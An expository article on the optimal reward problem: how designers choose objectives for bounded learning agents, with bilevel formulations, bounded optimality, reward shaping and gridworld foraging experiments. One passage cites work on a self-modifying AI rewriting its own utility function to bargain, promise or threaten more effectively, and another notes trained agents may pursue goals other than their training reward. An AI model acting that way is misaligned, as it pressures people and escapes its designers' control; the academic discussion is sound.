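# Choosing a learned agent's objective when the agent does not maximise expected utility

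## The designer's problem and the case of a perfect maximiser

An artificial agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a chess program, a mail-sorting machine or software that bids in auctions. The agent's *designer* is the person or firm that decides what it aims at, and its *objective* is what the designer gives its algorithm to pursue, such as a reward, a payment or a target. If the agent could always find the best available course of action, the designer's own goal would be the right objective. But real agents plan a few steps ahead, learn from limited experience or follow rules of thumb, so a designer can sometimes get better results by giving them a different objective.

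The designer's goal is distinct from the agent's objective, even where the two coincide. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian treated utility as a score on whole histories of the world that sits outside the agent and defines the designer's problem. A program may contain a copy of that score, but it need not; a thermostat, for example, has no representation of its owner's comfort.

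The other definitions can follow Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. A *history* $h$ is a sequence of observations and actions, $o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2$ and so on. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. The environment $e$ does the same for each new observation. Multiplying along a history gives its probability under the policy:

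$$P(h \mid \pi) = \prod_i e(o_i \mid o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})\; \pi(a_i \mid o_1, a_1, \dots, o_i)$$

The designer's utility $U(h)$ assigns a number to each history. The *expected utility* of a policy, $E[U(h) \mid \pi]$, is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each history under the policy. For example, a one-in-four chance of 8, and otherwise 0, has an expected utility of 2. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error, the objective is usually given as a *reward*, a number the agent receives after each step. The agent should make the total of these rewards large.

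### Two levels

Write $A(g)$ for the policy that the agent's algorithm $A$ produces when the designer feeds it the objective $g$. The designer's problem is then

$$\max_{g}\; E[U(h)], \qquad \text{where } h \text{ results from running } A(g) \text{ in the environment.}$$

This is a two-level, or *bilevel*, problem. At the upper level, the designer searches over objectives and judges each one by $U$. At the lower level, the algorithm responds to $g$ and does not use $U$ unless $g$ is $U$. The upper level is also called the *selector* and the lower level the *actor*.

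Economists study a similar problem, the principal-agent problem, in which an employer writes a contract for a worker. According to *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), the worker arrives with their own goals and the employer cannot fully observe how the worker uses the discretion the job allows, whereas the builder of an AI system has to decide which goals to give it. Work on AI alignment often also involves a designer and an agent, but it addresses a different concern. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the designer has a true reward function but cannot specify it exactly, so the agent optimises an approximation. Any difference between the two functions is a mistake in that setting, but in the two-level problem the designer may choose it deliberately. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) starts from the finding that the designer of a limited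 agent can benefit from giving it different goals from their own. *Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, calls the search for the best such goals the *optimal reward problem*, in which one reward function evaluates behaviour and another guides it.

What $A$ stands for depends on whether we assume the lower level succeeds at its own task. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) assumes it does, and scores each upper-level choice at an optimal solution of the lower level. *ARCANE* (2025), which casts alignment as a manager setting objectives for workers, also assumes this and has the workers give their best response. Without that assumption, $A(g)$ is whatever the algorithm ends up doing when run on $g$.

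### Why a perfect maximiser should get the designer's own utility

An *expected-utility maximiser* picks a policy with the highest expected value of $g$ among the available policies $\Pi$. The designer's expected utility from policy $\pi$ is $V(\pi) = E[U(h) \mid \pi]$.

1. Given $U$, the maximiser picks a policy $A(U)$ with $V(A(U)) \ge V(\pi)$ for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$. That is what maximising means.
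2. Given any other objective $g$, it picks some policy $A(g)$, which also belongs to $\Pi$.
3. Therefore $V(A(U)) \ge V(A(g))$.

So no objective is better for the designer than $U$. Others may be equally good if they leave the same policies optimal, as doubling $U$ or adding a constant does.

The proof is short because it uses a single expectation for both parties, which assumes that the designer and the agent agree on how likely each policy is to lead to each history. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates what can happen when an agent's beliefs are wrong: a pizza drone with a friendly goal sets the pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. The designer doesn't need full agreement, though. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, consider someone who shares her utility with an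 agent but not her beliefs. By a theorem they take from Dorst and colleagues, she should be willing to delegate every possible decision to the agent exactly when she *totally trusts* it: on learning that the agent expects some quantity to be at least $t$, she also expects it to be at least $t$. In their example, she thinks two states are equally likely and faces a bet that pays 1 for naming the true one and −1 for naming the other. If she chooses herself, her expected payoff is 0. The agent gives the true state a probability of 80% in one case and 90% in the other, so it always names the right state, and her expected payoff from delegating is 1.

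The set $\Pi$ must also stay the same whatever the objective. The proof compares objectives for a single agent and doesn't cover the choice between agents. For that choice, Herrmann and colleagues show that a misaligned agent with a wide reach, meaning access to better options and problems, can be a better delegate than a perfectly aligned one with few options.

The proof also assumes that thinking takes no time. Russell and Subramanian point out that any real program needs time to work out what is best, and the world keeps changing while it does so. A chess program that searches to the end of the game will choose the right move, but it may take $10^{50}$ times too long.

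### When others react to the objective

The remaining assumption is that nobody else responds to the choice of $g$. In the proof, the designer's payoff depends only on the agent's policy. If a competitor observes the objective, or adapts to the behaviour it produces, then $g$ also affects the payoff through the competitor's response, and $A(U)$ and $A(g)$ no longer face the same environment. The designer may then do better by giving even a perfect maximiser an objective other than $U$.

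Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, work out the designer's problem for two firms that each choose how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. Each firm tells a learning agent the unit cost and lets it choose the output. The agents minimise *regret*, the gap between what an agent earned and what the best fixed action would have earned in hindsight, and their average play settles at the equilibrium for the declared costs. If both firms declare their true costs, each produces 1/6 and earns 1/36. If one firm instead tells its agent that the cost is 3/8, the agent raises output to 1/4. That alone would reduce the firm's profit, but the rival's agent cuts its output to 1/8, so the firm earns 1/32 at its true cost. The rival can also misreport its cost. When both firms do so, each declares a cost of 2/5, produces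 1/5 and earns 1/50, which is less than each would earn if both were honest.

Neither agent has optimised badly here, since each ends up with a best reply to the other's average play. Kolumbus and Nisan note that their results also hold if the agents reach equilibrium in some other way. The firm gains because it understands, as its agent does not, that the rival will give way.

Economists had found the same thing among human managers. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, showed that owners who want only profit will almost never tell their managers to maximise profit, provided that rival managers know or learn of one another's incentives. Where firms compete on quantity, owners overpay managers for production, because rivals cut their output when they face an aggressive seller. Where firms compete on price with differentiated goods, owners pay managers less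 than their marginal profit. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) apply the idea to an AI system that can rewrite itself, which might change its own utility function to bargain, promise or threaten more effectively. This works only if others can see at least part of the function. A designer can ignore these effects if the agent acts alone, or if its objective stays secret and doesn't affect anyone else's behaviour.

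### Writing the designer's utility as a reward

To give the agent $U$, the designer must also express it in a form the agent accepts. Most reinforcement learners accept rewards step by step, and a designer's goal may not come in that form. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward. Bowling and colleagues worked out the conditions a goal must meet for this to hold.

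The argument starts with a ranking of probability distributions over histories and four axioms. Any two distributions can be compared (*completeness*). The ranking has no cycles (*transitivity*). Mixing the same third distribution into two others, in the same proportion, doesn't change how those two compare (*independence*). If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is as good as B (*continuity*). Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking satisfies all four axioms exactly when it orders distributions by the expected value of some utility function $u$. The agent's reward for each new step $t$ after history $h$ can then be the resulting rise in utility, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$.

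That reward depends on everything that has happened so far, and a limited agent may have no room to remember it. A reward that depends on the latest step alone needs a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, putting a step $t$ in front of two histories may shrink the difference in value between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, between 0 and 1, and may not disturb their comparison in any other way. Utility then unrolls step by step:

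$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

Some goals fail the test. For example, a designer who finds justice and mercy incomparable violates completeness, and no single reward captures what that designer wants. For goals that pass, the result also holds when the preferences belong to a designer and a separate agent does the learning. It shows that some reward ranks policies as the designer would, but leaves open whether a particular learner trained on that reward will find a highly ranked policy.

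### A planner that looks one step ahead

The smallest example of the gap has two steps. An agent can take 1 now, which ends the episode, or take 0 now and collect 10 at the next step. The designer wants the largest total, which is 10. A one-step planner compares only immediate rewards, so it takes the 1 when given the designer's own reward.

Now the designer adds a bonus of 2 for the first step towards the 10. The planner compares 1 with 2 and takes the step. The 10 is then within reach at its next decision, and it takes that too. It has collected 12 by its own objective. The designer, who places no value on the bonus itself, gets 10 instead of the 1 the planner would have collected without it. Any bonus above 1 would have had the same effect on the planner's choices.

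A planner that looks all the way ahead compares 1 with 10 from the start, so it doesn't need the bonus. The bonus does no harm in this environment, but it can if the 10 is there only half the time and the agent can see at the start whether it is. With the designer's reward alone, the full-depth planner goes for the 10 when it is there and takes the 1 when it is not, averaging 5.5. With the bonus added, when the 10 is missing, the planner prefers the bonus of 2 to the reward of 1, so it walks to where the 10 would have been and the designer gets 0.

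| What the designer earns on average | Designer's own reward | Reward plus bonus |
|---|---|---|
| One-step planner, 10 always there | 1 | 10 |
| Full-depth planner, 10 always there | 10 | 10 |
| One-step planner, 10 there half the time | 1 | 5 |
| Full-depth planner, 10 there half the time | 5.5 | 5 |

The bottom two rows have the same designer and the same world, but the best objective still differs between the planners. The bonus replaces a calculation that the one-step planner never makes, so the designer has to make it instead. If the 10 is there with probability $p$, the bonus yields $10p$ on average instead of a sure 1, so it helps only when $p$ is above 1/10. A designer who can give the bonus only when the 10 is visible does better, getting the full 5.5 from the one-step planner.

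### The best program a machine can run

Russell and Subramanian's concept of bounded optimality gives an upper limit on how well a limited agent can do with a well-chosen objective. They define a perfectly rational agent as one that follows the policy with the highest expected utility among all policies. Often no program can carry out that policy on the agent's machine, because the next observation arrives before the computation ends. They therefore propose a *bounded-optimal* agent, which runs the program with the highest expected utility for the designer among all the programs its machine can run.

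A deadline can make a lower-quality decision rule the better choice. Suppose a mail sorter can choose between two rules for reading an address, one with quality 0.5 that takes five seconds and another with quality 0.7 that takes seven. If the next letter arrives after six seconds, the bounded-optimal program uses the first rule, because the second would not produce an answer in time.

Choosing an objective for a fixed algorithm is a weaker lever than choosing the program outright. Write $l^*$ for the bounded-optimal program and $\pi^*$ for the perfectly rational policy. Then

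$$V(A(U)) \;\le\; \max_g V(A(g)) \;\le\; V(l^*) \;\le\; V(\pi^*)$$

The first inequality holds because the designer's own utility is one of the candidate objectives. The second holds because the algorithm, combined with each possible objective, yields only some of the programs the machine can run. The third holds because the programs the machine can run carry out only some of the conceivable policies. In the one-step planner example, a 10 is there half the time, the only tool is an unconditional bonus, and the machine could look two steps ahead. The four values are then 1, 5, 5.5 and 5.5. For a perfect maximiser, all four are equal.

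### Will capable agents be maximisers anyway?

A well-known argument implies that these gaps are only a temporary problem. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* presents it from the proponents' side, arguing that agents who depart from expected utility lose things they value. Someone who pays $1 to swap an apple for an orange, and another $1 to swap back, ends up with the same apple and $2 less. Levine describes how competition might then weed out agents with such preferences. *Selection Theorems*, a post on the Alignment Forum, states the general claim that any strategy not dominated by another is equivalent to maximising expected utility. If capable agents avoid such losses, they will act as maximisers, whatever their internal workings.

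The philosopher Adam Bales rejects every step of this in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, which Harris summarises for the Global Priorities Institute. Competition does not remove all exploitable preferences. Company boards often decide by majority vote, and three directors who rank options as XYZ, YZX and ZXY will collectively prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies survive this because a weakness does no harm if nobody is in a position to exploit it. Consistency across every conceivable choice requires an intractable amount of computation, and it does not protect an agent against a trader who knows the stock market better.

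An agent can also avoid exploitation without being a maximiser. One that refuses every gamble with any chance of disaster, however small the chance and however large the prize, violates continuity, yet nobody can lead it into a guaranteed loss. Even if every unexploitable agent were a maximiser, knowing this would predict little, because some utility function fits any behaviour. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* gives the example of a rock, whose behaviour fits a utility function that ranks sitting still highest.

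A defender can answer the objection about continuity by assuming the axiom. The rock example is harder to answer, because calling an agent a maximiser doesn't let us predict anything without outside knowledge of what the agent is likely to value. Bales leaves open a weaker claim, that AI systems will be close to consistent in situations where someone is likely to exploit them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes the standard itself, arguing that alignment research should move past the thesis that rational agency is expected-utility maximisation.

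Even if Bales were wrong on every count, coherence theorems would leave a further gap for the designer. Their conclusion is that an agent acts as if it maximised *some* utility function, but the proof that $U$ is the best objective requires an agent that maximises the function the designer gives it.

### Three ways of not being a maximiser

Agents can miss that standard for different reasons, and what the designer can do about it depends on the reason.

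Many agents pursue the objective they receive but fall short because they lack foresight, memory or experience. *General agents contain world models* (2025) quantifies this kind of limit by defining a bounded agent in terms of its failure rate relative to an optimal agent and a maximum goal depth, beyond which the bound on that rate is no longer guaranteed. The one-step planner is an agent of this kind, and the remedy is to choose an objective that makes up for the capacity it lacks.

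Other agents do not try to maximise at all. Herbert Simon's satisficing agents, which Russell and Subramanian discuss, deliberate only until they find a solution that meets a preset aspiration level. More computing power would not turn such an agent into a maximiser. Its designer has to choose the aspiration level as well as the scale, and the proof for $g = U$ gives no guidance on how to set that level.

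With trained systems, a designer can reward one thing in training and get an agent that pursues another, perhaps very competently. Levine warns against assuming that an agent trained on a reward function will adopt that function as its utility; often it does not, especially when the world it meets after training differs from the one it trained in. The designer still chooses $g$, but $g$ now affects the agent only through training. Levine considers a theory that could predict an agent's effective goals from its training process to be among the important advances AI safety could hope for.

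## A planner that cannot look far enough ahead

In the two-step example, a planner with no foresight did better with a bonus that its designer did not value. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) looked for the same effect in agents that have to learn about their surroundings while they plan. They asked whether an agent's goals should be the same as its designer's, a question that reinforcement learning researchers seldom ask. Assuming the goals should be the same simplifies design, because the designer doesn't have to find a second reward function. They concluded that limited agents should often have different goals from their designers, and that the right goals depend on what limits the agent.

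They call the reward that expresses the designer's utility the *objective reward*, and the agent's objective the *internal reward*. The optimal reward problem is the two-level problem with the search limited to reward functions the designer is willing to consider. Sorg (2011) extends this work in a doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem*, and credits the idea to Singh, Lewis and Barto, who posed the problem in 2009 with evolution as the designer. Experiments are needed to find out how much a designer gains by solving it.

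### Six kinds of agent

Besides its reward, an agent has settings such as how deep it plans and how fast it learns. A designer may use familiar settings or look for the best ones the machine can run. In principle, a designer with unlimited computing power could choose among all possible ways of turning histories into actions. Combining these three cases with the two kinds of reward gives six agents.

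| The agent pursues | Familiar settings | Best settings the machine can run | Best settings without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer's reward | A | B | C |
| The best internal reward | D | E | F |

The designer's reward is the yardstick for all six. Moving right or down in the table widens the designer's choice, and the best option in a wider choice is at least as good. Therefore

$$A \le B \le C \le F, \qquad A \le D \le E \le F, \qquad B \le E.$$

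That much follows from the definitions. Sorg and colleagues also conjecture that E is strictly better than B for many environments and machines, and that internal rewards bring no gain to an unlimited agent. The paper states the second conjecture as an equality between E and F. This looks like a slip for C and F, because the reason given is that an unlimited agent can already maximise the designer's reward. The thesis compares the two unlimited agents, and in that form the claim can be proved. The unlimited settings include every possible behaviour, so C already behaves as well as any agent can. E is therefore never better than C, and the only open question is how often, and by how much, E beats B.

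Nobody can test that directly, because finding the best settings for B and E is usually intractable. The experiments instead compare A with an approximation of D, the same agent with and without a specially chosen reward. A gain shows that a reward can make up for a particular limit, but not how much of the gain would remain if the designer had also tuned everything else.

### A bird looking for worms

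The first experiment puts a simulated bird in a three-by-three grid. Walls separate the rows into dead-end corridors, and a worm lies at the right-hand end of one of them. The bird can move in four directions or eat. After it eats the worm, it is satiated for one step, and a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer earns 1 for each step on which the bird is satiated and cares only about the long-run average, so the speed of learning doesn't count. The bird observes its own position, whether it is hungry, and where the worm is.

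The bird learns a model of the grid by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state. It then values each action by looking $d$ steps ahead:

$$Q_d(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \hat{T}(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{d-1}(s',a')\big], \qquad Q_0 = 0.$$

$\hat{T}(s' \mid s,a)$ is the estimated probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$, and $\gamma$, here 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. The bird takes the action with the highest value and breaks ties at random. At depth 0 all actions tie, so it moves at random. The longest trip, from the end of the top corridor to the end of the bottom one, takes six moves and a bite, and the reward comes one step later. A bird with a depth of 8 can therefore always find a reward, so in this grid depth 8 works as well as unlimited depth.

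A shallower bird with the designer's reward has a problem whenever the worm is too far away. It observes exactly where the worm is, but no sequence of actions within its search reaches a reward, so every action has a value of 0 and it wanders at random. Sorg and colleagues wanted a reward that would make it search systematically instead. They added a recency feature,

$$\varphi_c(s,a) = 1 - \frac{1}{c},$$

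where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took action $a$ in state $s$. An action it took one step ago scores 0, one it took two steps ago scores 0.5, and one it took ten steps ago scores 0.9. The internal reward is $\beta_E\,\varphi_E + \beta_c\,\varphi_c$, where $\varphi_E$ is 1 when the bird is satiated and 0 otherwise. Weights of 1 and 0 give back the designer's reward.

For each depth from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best pair of weights using runs of 10,000 steps, then tested that pair in 200 trials of 200,000 steps each. At depth 0 the reward made no difference, since the bird ignores it. At depth 8 and above, the designer's own reward already produced optimal foraging. At the depths in between, the internal reward helped a lot. In some cases, a bird of depth $d$ with the internal reward did at least as well as a bird of depth $d+2$ with the designer's.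 They expect the same pattern with other kinds of limit, because an agent needs some ability before any reward can steer it, and a very able agent has no shortcomings for a reward to correct.

### A bird that cannot see its food

In the second experiment, the bird plans to an effectively unlimited depth but can see the worm only when standing on it. The bird still learns its model as if its current observation described the whole state of the world.

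| Agent | Weight on eating | Weight on recency | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Designer's reward | 1 | 0 | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Best internal reward | 0.147 | 0.989 | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unbounded agent | – | – | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

With the designer's reward, the bird did several hundred times worse than chance. Sorg reports that it tends to get stuck exploring the same location repeatedly, and the rules of the grid suggest why. A worm stays at one of the three corridor ends until the bird eats it, and the next worm then appears at one of the other two. But after its first worm, the bird's model contains only one place where food has ever turned up, so the bird goes back there. Each failed visit lowers the model's estimate of finding a worm there, but never to zero, and the model contains no other source of food. The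 bird's observations do not show that it has just eaten there, so it cannot work out that the spot must be empty. A bird that moves at random eventually walks into the right corridor.

With the best internal reward, the bird ate about 65% as many worms as the unbounded agent, which keeps track of the corridor ends where the worm could still be. The weight on recency is nearly seven times the weight on eating. Sorg explains that the bonus has to encourage exploration and also outweigh the model's false predictions of food nearby. The value of $c$ depends on the bird's history, which the bird's state leaves out, so the reward also gives the planner a memory it otherwise lacks.

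### When the agent's model is wrong

Two further experiments used birds whose models could not represent part of the world. In one, the middle of the grid was a dark room of two squares that the bird's location sensor could not tell apart. With the designer's reward, the bird kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. It earned 0.0138 per step.

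The remedy was a penalty for visiting places where the model makes errors. The bird's moves also fail at random one time in ten, so to distinguish these failures from a bad model, the penalty averages signed errors, which tend to cancel out when the model is right. A small bonus for rarely tried actions, which fades with experience, encourages the bird to build a model. With the best weights, the bird walked the long way round and earned 0.0895, close to the 0.0903 of the best agent that avoids the room. An unbounded agent would probably walk straight through, so the best reward for this bird leads it to behave differently from an ideal agent.

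In the other experiment, a fan blows the bird away from the worm, but in the bird's model the worm's position has no effect on the bird's movement. The best internal reward raised earnings from 0.0335 to 0.0806, compared with 0.0826 for the best agent that avoids the fan. The reward tuned for the dark room earned 0.0782 here without adjustment, and a single rounded set of weights worked well in both grids.

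Sorg and colleagues built all these grids themselves, so they also used a standard test, the acrobot, a two-link robot arm that has to swing its tip above a line using only a motor at the elbow. The agent learned by Q-learning, which estimates each action's long-term value by trial and error, and it stored these estimates at a limited resolution. Adding a reward for the height of the tip reduced the time to complete 50 swings at every resolution except the coarsest.

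### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

An older approach adds bonuses without changing what is optimal. Designers had long used extra rewards to speed up learning, sometimes with odd results. Sorg recalls a simulated cyclist that received a small bonus for riding towards its goal. Until its designers also penalised riding away, it rode in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) solved the problem with *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds to the reward for each step

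$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for the case without discounting ($\gamma = 1$): the bonuses around any closed loop must add up to zero, so riding in circles earns nothing. The general argument adds up the bonuses along a path of $H$ steps. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

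$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^H\,\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero as the path gets longer. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which shifts the score of every policy that starts in $s_0$ by the same amount, so the optimal policies stay optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other kind of added bonus can guarantee this in every environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result to the full set of reward transformations that preserve optimal policies.

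For a planner that stops after $H$ steps, the term $\gamma^H\,\Phi(s_H)$ does not vanish. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, show that shaping such a planner's reward is equivalent to scoring the states where its search ends, as chess programs do when they evaluate a position. The ideal score is the optimal value function $V^*(s)$, the most reward that any policy can expect from $s$ onwards. With $\Phi = V^*$ and a correct model, a one-step planner values an action at

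$$\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\big] - V^*(s).$$

The sum is the true long-term value of taking $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. The term $V^*(s)$ is the same for every action, so the planner always picks an optimal action.

The two-step example shows how this differs from a flat bonus. Suppose again that the 10 is there half the time, that the planner can see at the start whether it is there, and that there is no discounting.

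- If the 10 is there, $V^*$ at the start is 10. Taking the 1 scores $1 + 0 - 10 = -9$, and stepping towards the 10 scores $0 + 10 - 10 = 0$.
- If the 10 is missing, $V^*$ at the start is 1. Taking the 1 scores $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$, and stepping forward scores $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$.

The one-step planner now chooses correctly in both cases and earns 5.5 on average. So does the full-depth planner, which had chosen wrongly because of the flat bonus of 2. But a designer who can write down $V^*$ has already solved the agent's problem, and in practice designers have to estimate $V^*$.

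The recency bonus fails the loop test because a tour of the corridors collects one bonus after another and ends where it began. The bonus therefore changes which policies are optimal. A perfect maximiser with the weights from the second experiment would give up worms whenever revisiting neglected squares earned more reward. The change was deliberate in these experiments because a bird that cannot see its food should keep exploring for ever, whereas shaping is meant to help an agent settle sooner into the designer's optimal policy. A designer can also use the recency bonus without knowing where the food is, because recency depends only on what the agent has done, while a good potential depends on the environment.

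Neither method is always better. If a planner's only flaw is its limited depth, the potential $V^*$ corrects that flaw completely, so no other reward can beat it. This applies to the bird that could see the worm, once its model was accurate. The recency bonus was the best reward in a two-feature family, but $V^*$ would have made the bird optimal at any depth above 0.

Large problems have too many possible outcomes for a planner to examine them all, so planners often sample some, which introduces errors throughout the search. A potential can only adjust the score at the end of each path, whereas an unrestricted reward can also distinguish between paths that start and end in the same states. In the thesis, Sorg tested this on a small maze with pits, where unrestricted rewards did better than potentials. In the board game Othello, unrestricted rewards had no advantage when the planner looked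 2 moves ahead and a clear one at 16. At 32, the best rewards of each kind were statistically indistinguishable, perhaps because the planner sampled only 100 paths per decision, too few for paths of that length.

### Improving the planner instead

A designer whose planner looks three steps ahead could make it look further. In the three-corridor grid, looking eight steps ahead removes any need for an internal reward. Finding a good reward also takes computation, which the 2010 experiments did not count, although they simulated the agent for thousands of steps to score each candidate. Sorg acknowledges that the thesis ignores this computation as well.

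Bratman and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the 2010 paper, reply by accounting for the computation spent searching for a better reward. They call it *weak mitigation* when a better reward exists, regardless of the computation needed to find it, and *strong mitigation* when the designer gains even after that computation is counted. Weak mitigation can still be useful if the designer searches once and then uses the reward for a long time. To test for strong mitigation, they built agents that divide their computing time between planning and looking for better rewards as they go. They compared these with agents that spend all their time planning with the designer's reward, giving both the same processor time per decision.

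In a foraging grid of five by three squares, agents with less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision did better by searching for a good reward function than by planning deeper. With more time, deeper planning was better, and a planner of depth 11 acted optimally with its original reward. In a larger grid, with a planner that samples paths, the threshold was about 8 milliseconds. When that planner also had to learn its model of the grid, the agents that searched for reward functions did better at every time budget tested, partly because the rewards they found made them explore and so learn the model faster.

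In Othello, searching for rewards nearly doubled the time per decision at the largest setting. Agents that searched still won more often against an opponent that did not adapt than conventional agents given the same amount of time. In a simulated taxi task, an agent that looked for one reward to use everywhere did badly, while one that chose rewards according to the situation did well on small budgets, but only when it had a model of the task from the start.

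The reply therefore works for designers who are short of computing time, and the threshold depends on the task. Bratman and colleagues say they built the simple environments to illustrate how rewards can match limits, so Othello is the more persuasive case.

A more radical objection is that the designer could skip rewards and write the agent's behaviour directly. Sorg points out that rewards can do this too. Given any policy $\pi$, the designer can give a reward of 0 for the action $\pi$ would take and −1 for every other action. A one-step planner will then follow $\pi$, however poor its model of the world. At the other extreme, a reward of 1 for reaching a goal leaves the planner to work out every step. Most useful rewards lie between these extremes, and the less limited the agent, the closer the designer can get to rewarding only the goal. Rewarding a goal has the advantage that the agent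 works out how to reach it in each new environment, as the birds did when their reward carried over from the dark room to the fan.

So if the reward can be any function, choosing an objective gives the designer as much control as choosing the whole program. But the reward function usually runs on the same machine as the agent, and a complicated one could take over all of the agent's computation. When the reward function's computation is counted too, the agent can still do no better than the best program the machine can run.

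## The hungry-thirsty gridworld and rewards fitted to one learner

The birds in the earlier experiments planned ahead with a model of their grid. An agent can also learn without a model, by adjusting its estimate of how good each action is as rewards come in, and its main weakness may then be slow learning. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) used such an agent when they posed the optimal reward problem in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* They were thinking of evolution, in which natural selection depends on reproductive success but an animal learns from more immediate rewards, such as food and play.

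The agent lives in a six-by-six grid, with walls it can pass only through gaps. One corner has food and another has water. These corners stay the same within a life but differ from one life to the next. The agent can move in four directions, eat or drink. Eating ends its hunger for one step. Drinking ends its thirst, which then returns with a 10% chance at each step. A thirsty agent cannot eat. The designer counts the steps on which the agent is not hungry, and places no value on drinking.

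### Learning one step at a time

The agent uses Q-learning. It keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, each for the total discounted reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as it can afterwards. The state consists of its position, whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty. When an action leads from $s$ to $s'$ and brings a reward $r$, the agent updates one entry:

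$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\big].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, as it was for the birds. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one.

Given unlimited experience, the agent's estimates converge and it learns an optimal policy for whatever reward it receives. But this agent lives for only 75,000 steps, and the designer evaluates it on all of them. Each update carries information back by just one step. The first meal raises the estimate for eating at that spot, a later visit raises the estimate for the move before it, and so on back towards the water, which can be 16 steps away.

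### The best of 3,240 rewards

Singh and colleagues let the reward depend only on hunger and thirst, so a reward function was a set of four numbers between −1 and 1. They tried 3,240 of these. For each one they simulated agents in many randomly drawn grids, picked the best learning and exploration rates from a coarse list, and averaged the designer's score. This was the winner:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
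|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the top row matters most. The difference between its two entries, 0.04, is the penalty for thirst. Every reward function that outperformed the best one without a thirst penalty penalised thirst, and performance peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04. With large penalties, the agent was rarely thirsty but didn't eat often enough. A small penalty probably helps because drinking immediately improves the reward, so the agent can learn to drink before its value estimates at the water reflect the later meal.

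The most obvious objective rewards the agent only for what the designer values, with a positive reward when it is fed and 0 otherwise. The best reward of this form did very poorly. Singh and colleagues presume that this was because it lacks the negative values that would have made the agent explore. All the agent's estimates start within 0.001 of zero. If each hungry step gives a reward of -0.05 and the learning rate is 0.1, trying an action that leads nowhere lowers its estimate by about 0.005. This puts it below every untried action, so the agent tries something else next time. If hungry steps give a reward of 0, a useless action still looks about as good as an untried one, and the agent depends on its occasional random moves to find food.

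A perfect maximiser in this task would treat rewards of 1 and 0 like rewards of 0.95 and −0.05, because the two pairs differ only by a constant. They affect this learner differently because its estimates start near zero.

In another task, the food was inside boxes that the agent had to open. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening a box rewarding in itself, so the agent already knew how to open boxes when food appeared. With the best reward based only on eating, the agent had to start learning this when the food appeared.

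### Does the best reward suit another learner?

A designer who searches in this way tests every reward on one kind of learner. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when the learner changes. They borrowed the idea of overfitting from supervised learning, where a model can fit its training data closely and still do badly on new data. They replaced data with *learning contexts*, each made up of an algorithm, its settings and an environment.

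Let $M$ be the designer's measure of success, $D_1$ the contexts in which the designer tested the reward, and $D$ a wider range of contexts. A reward function $r_1$ is *overfitted* to $D_1$ if there is another reward function $r_2$ such that

$$E[M \mid r_1, D_1] > E[M \mid r_2, D_1] \quad\text{and}\quad E[M \mid r_1, D] < E[M \mid r_2, D].$$

So $r_1$ does better with the learners the designer tried, but worse across the wider range.

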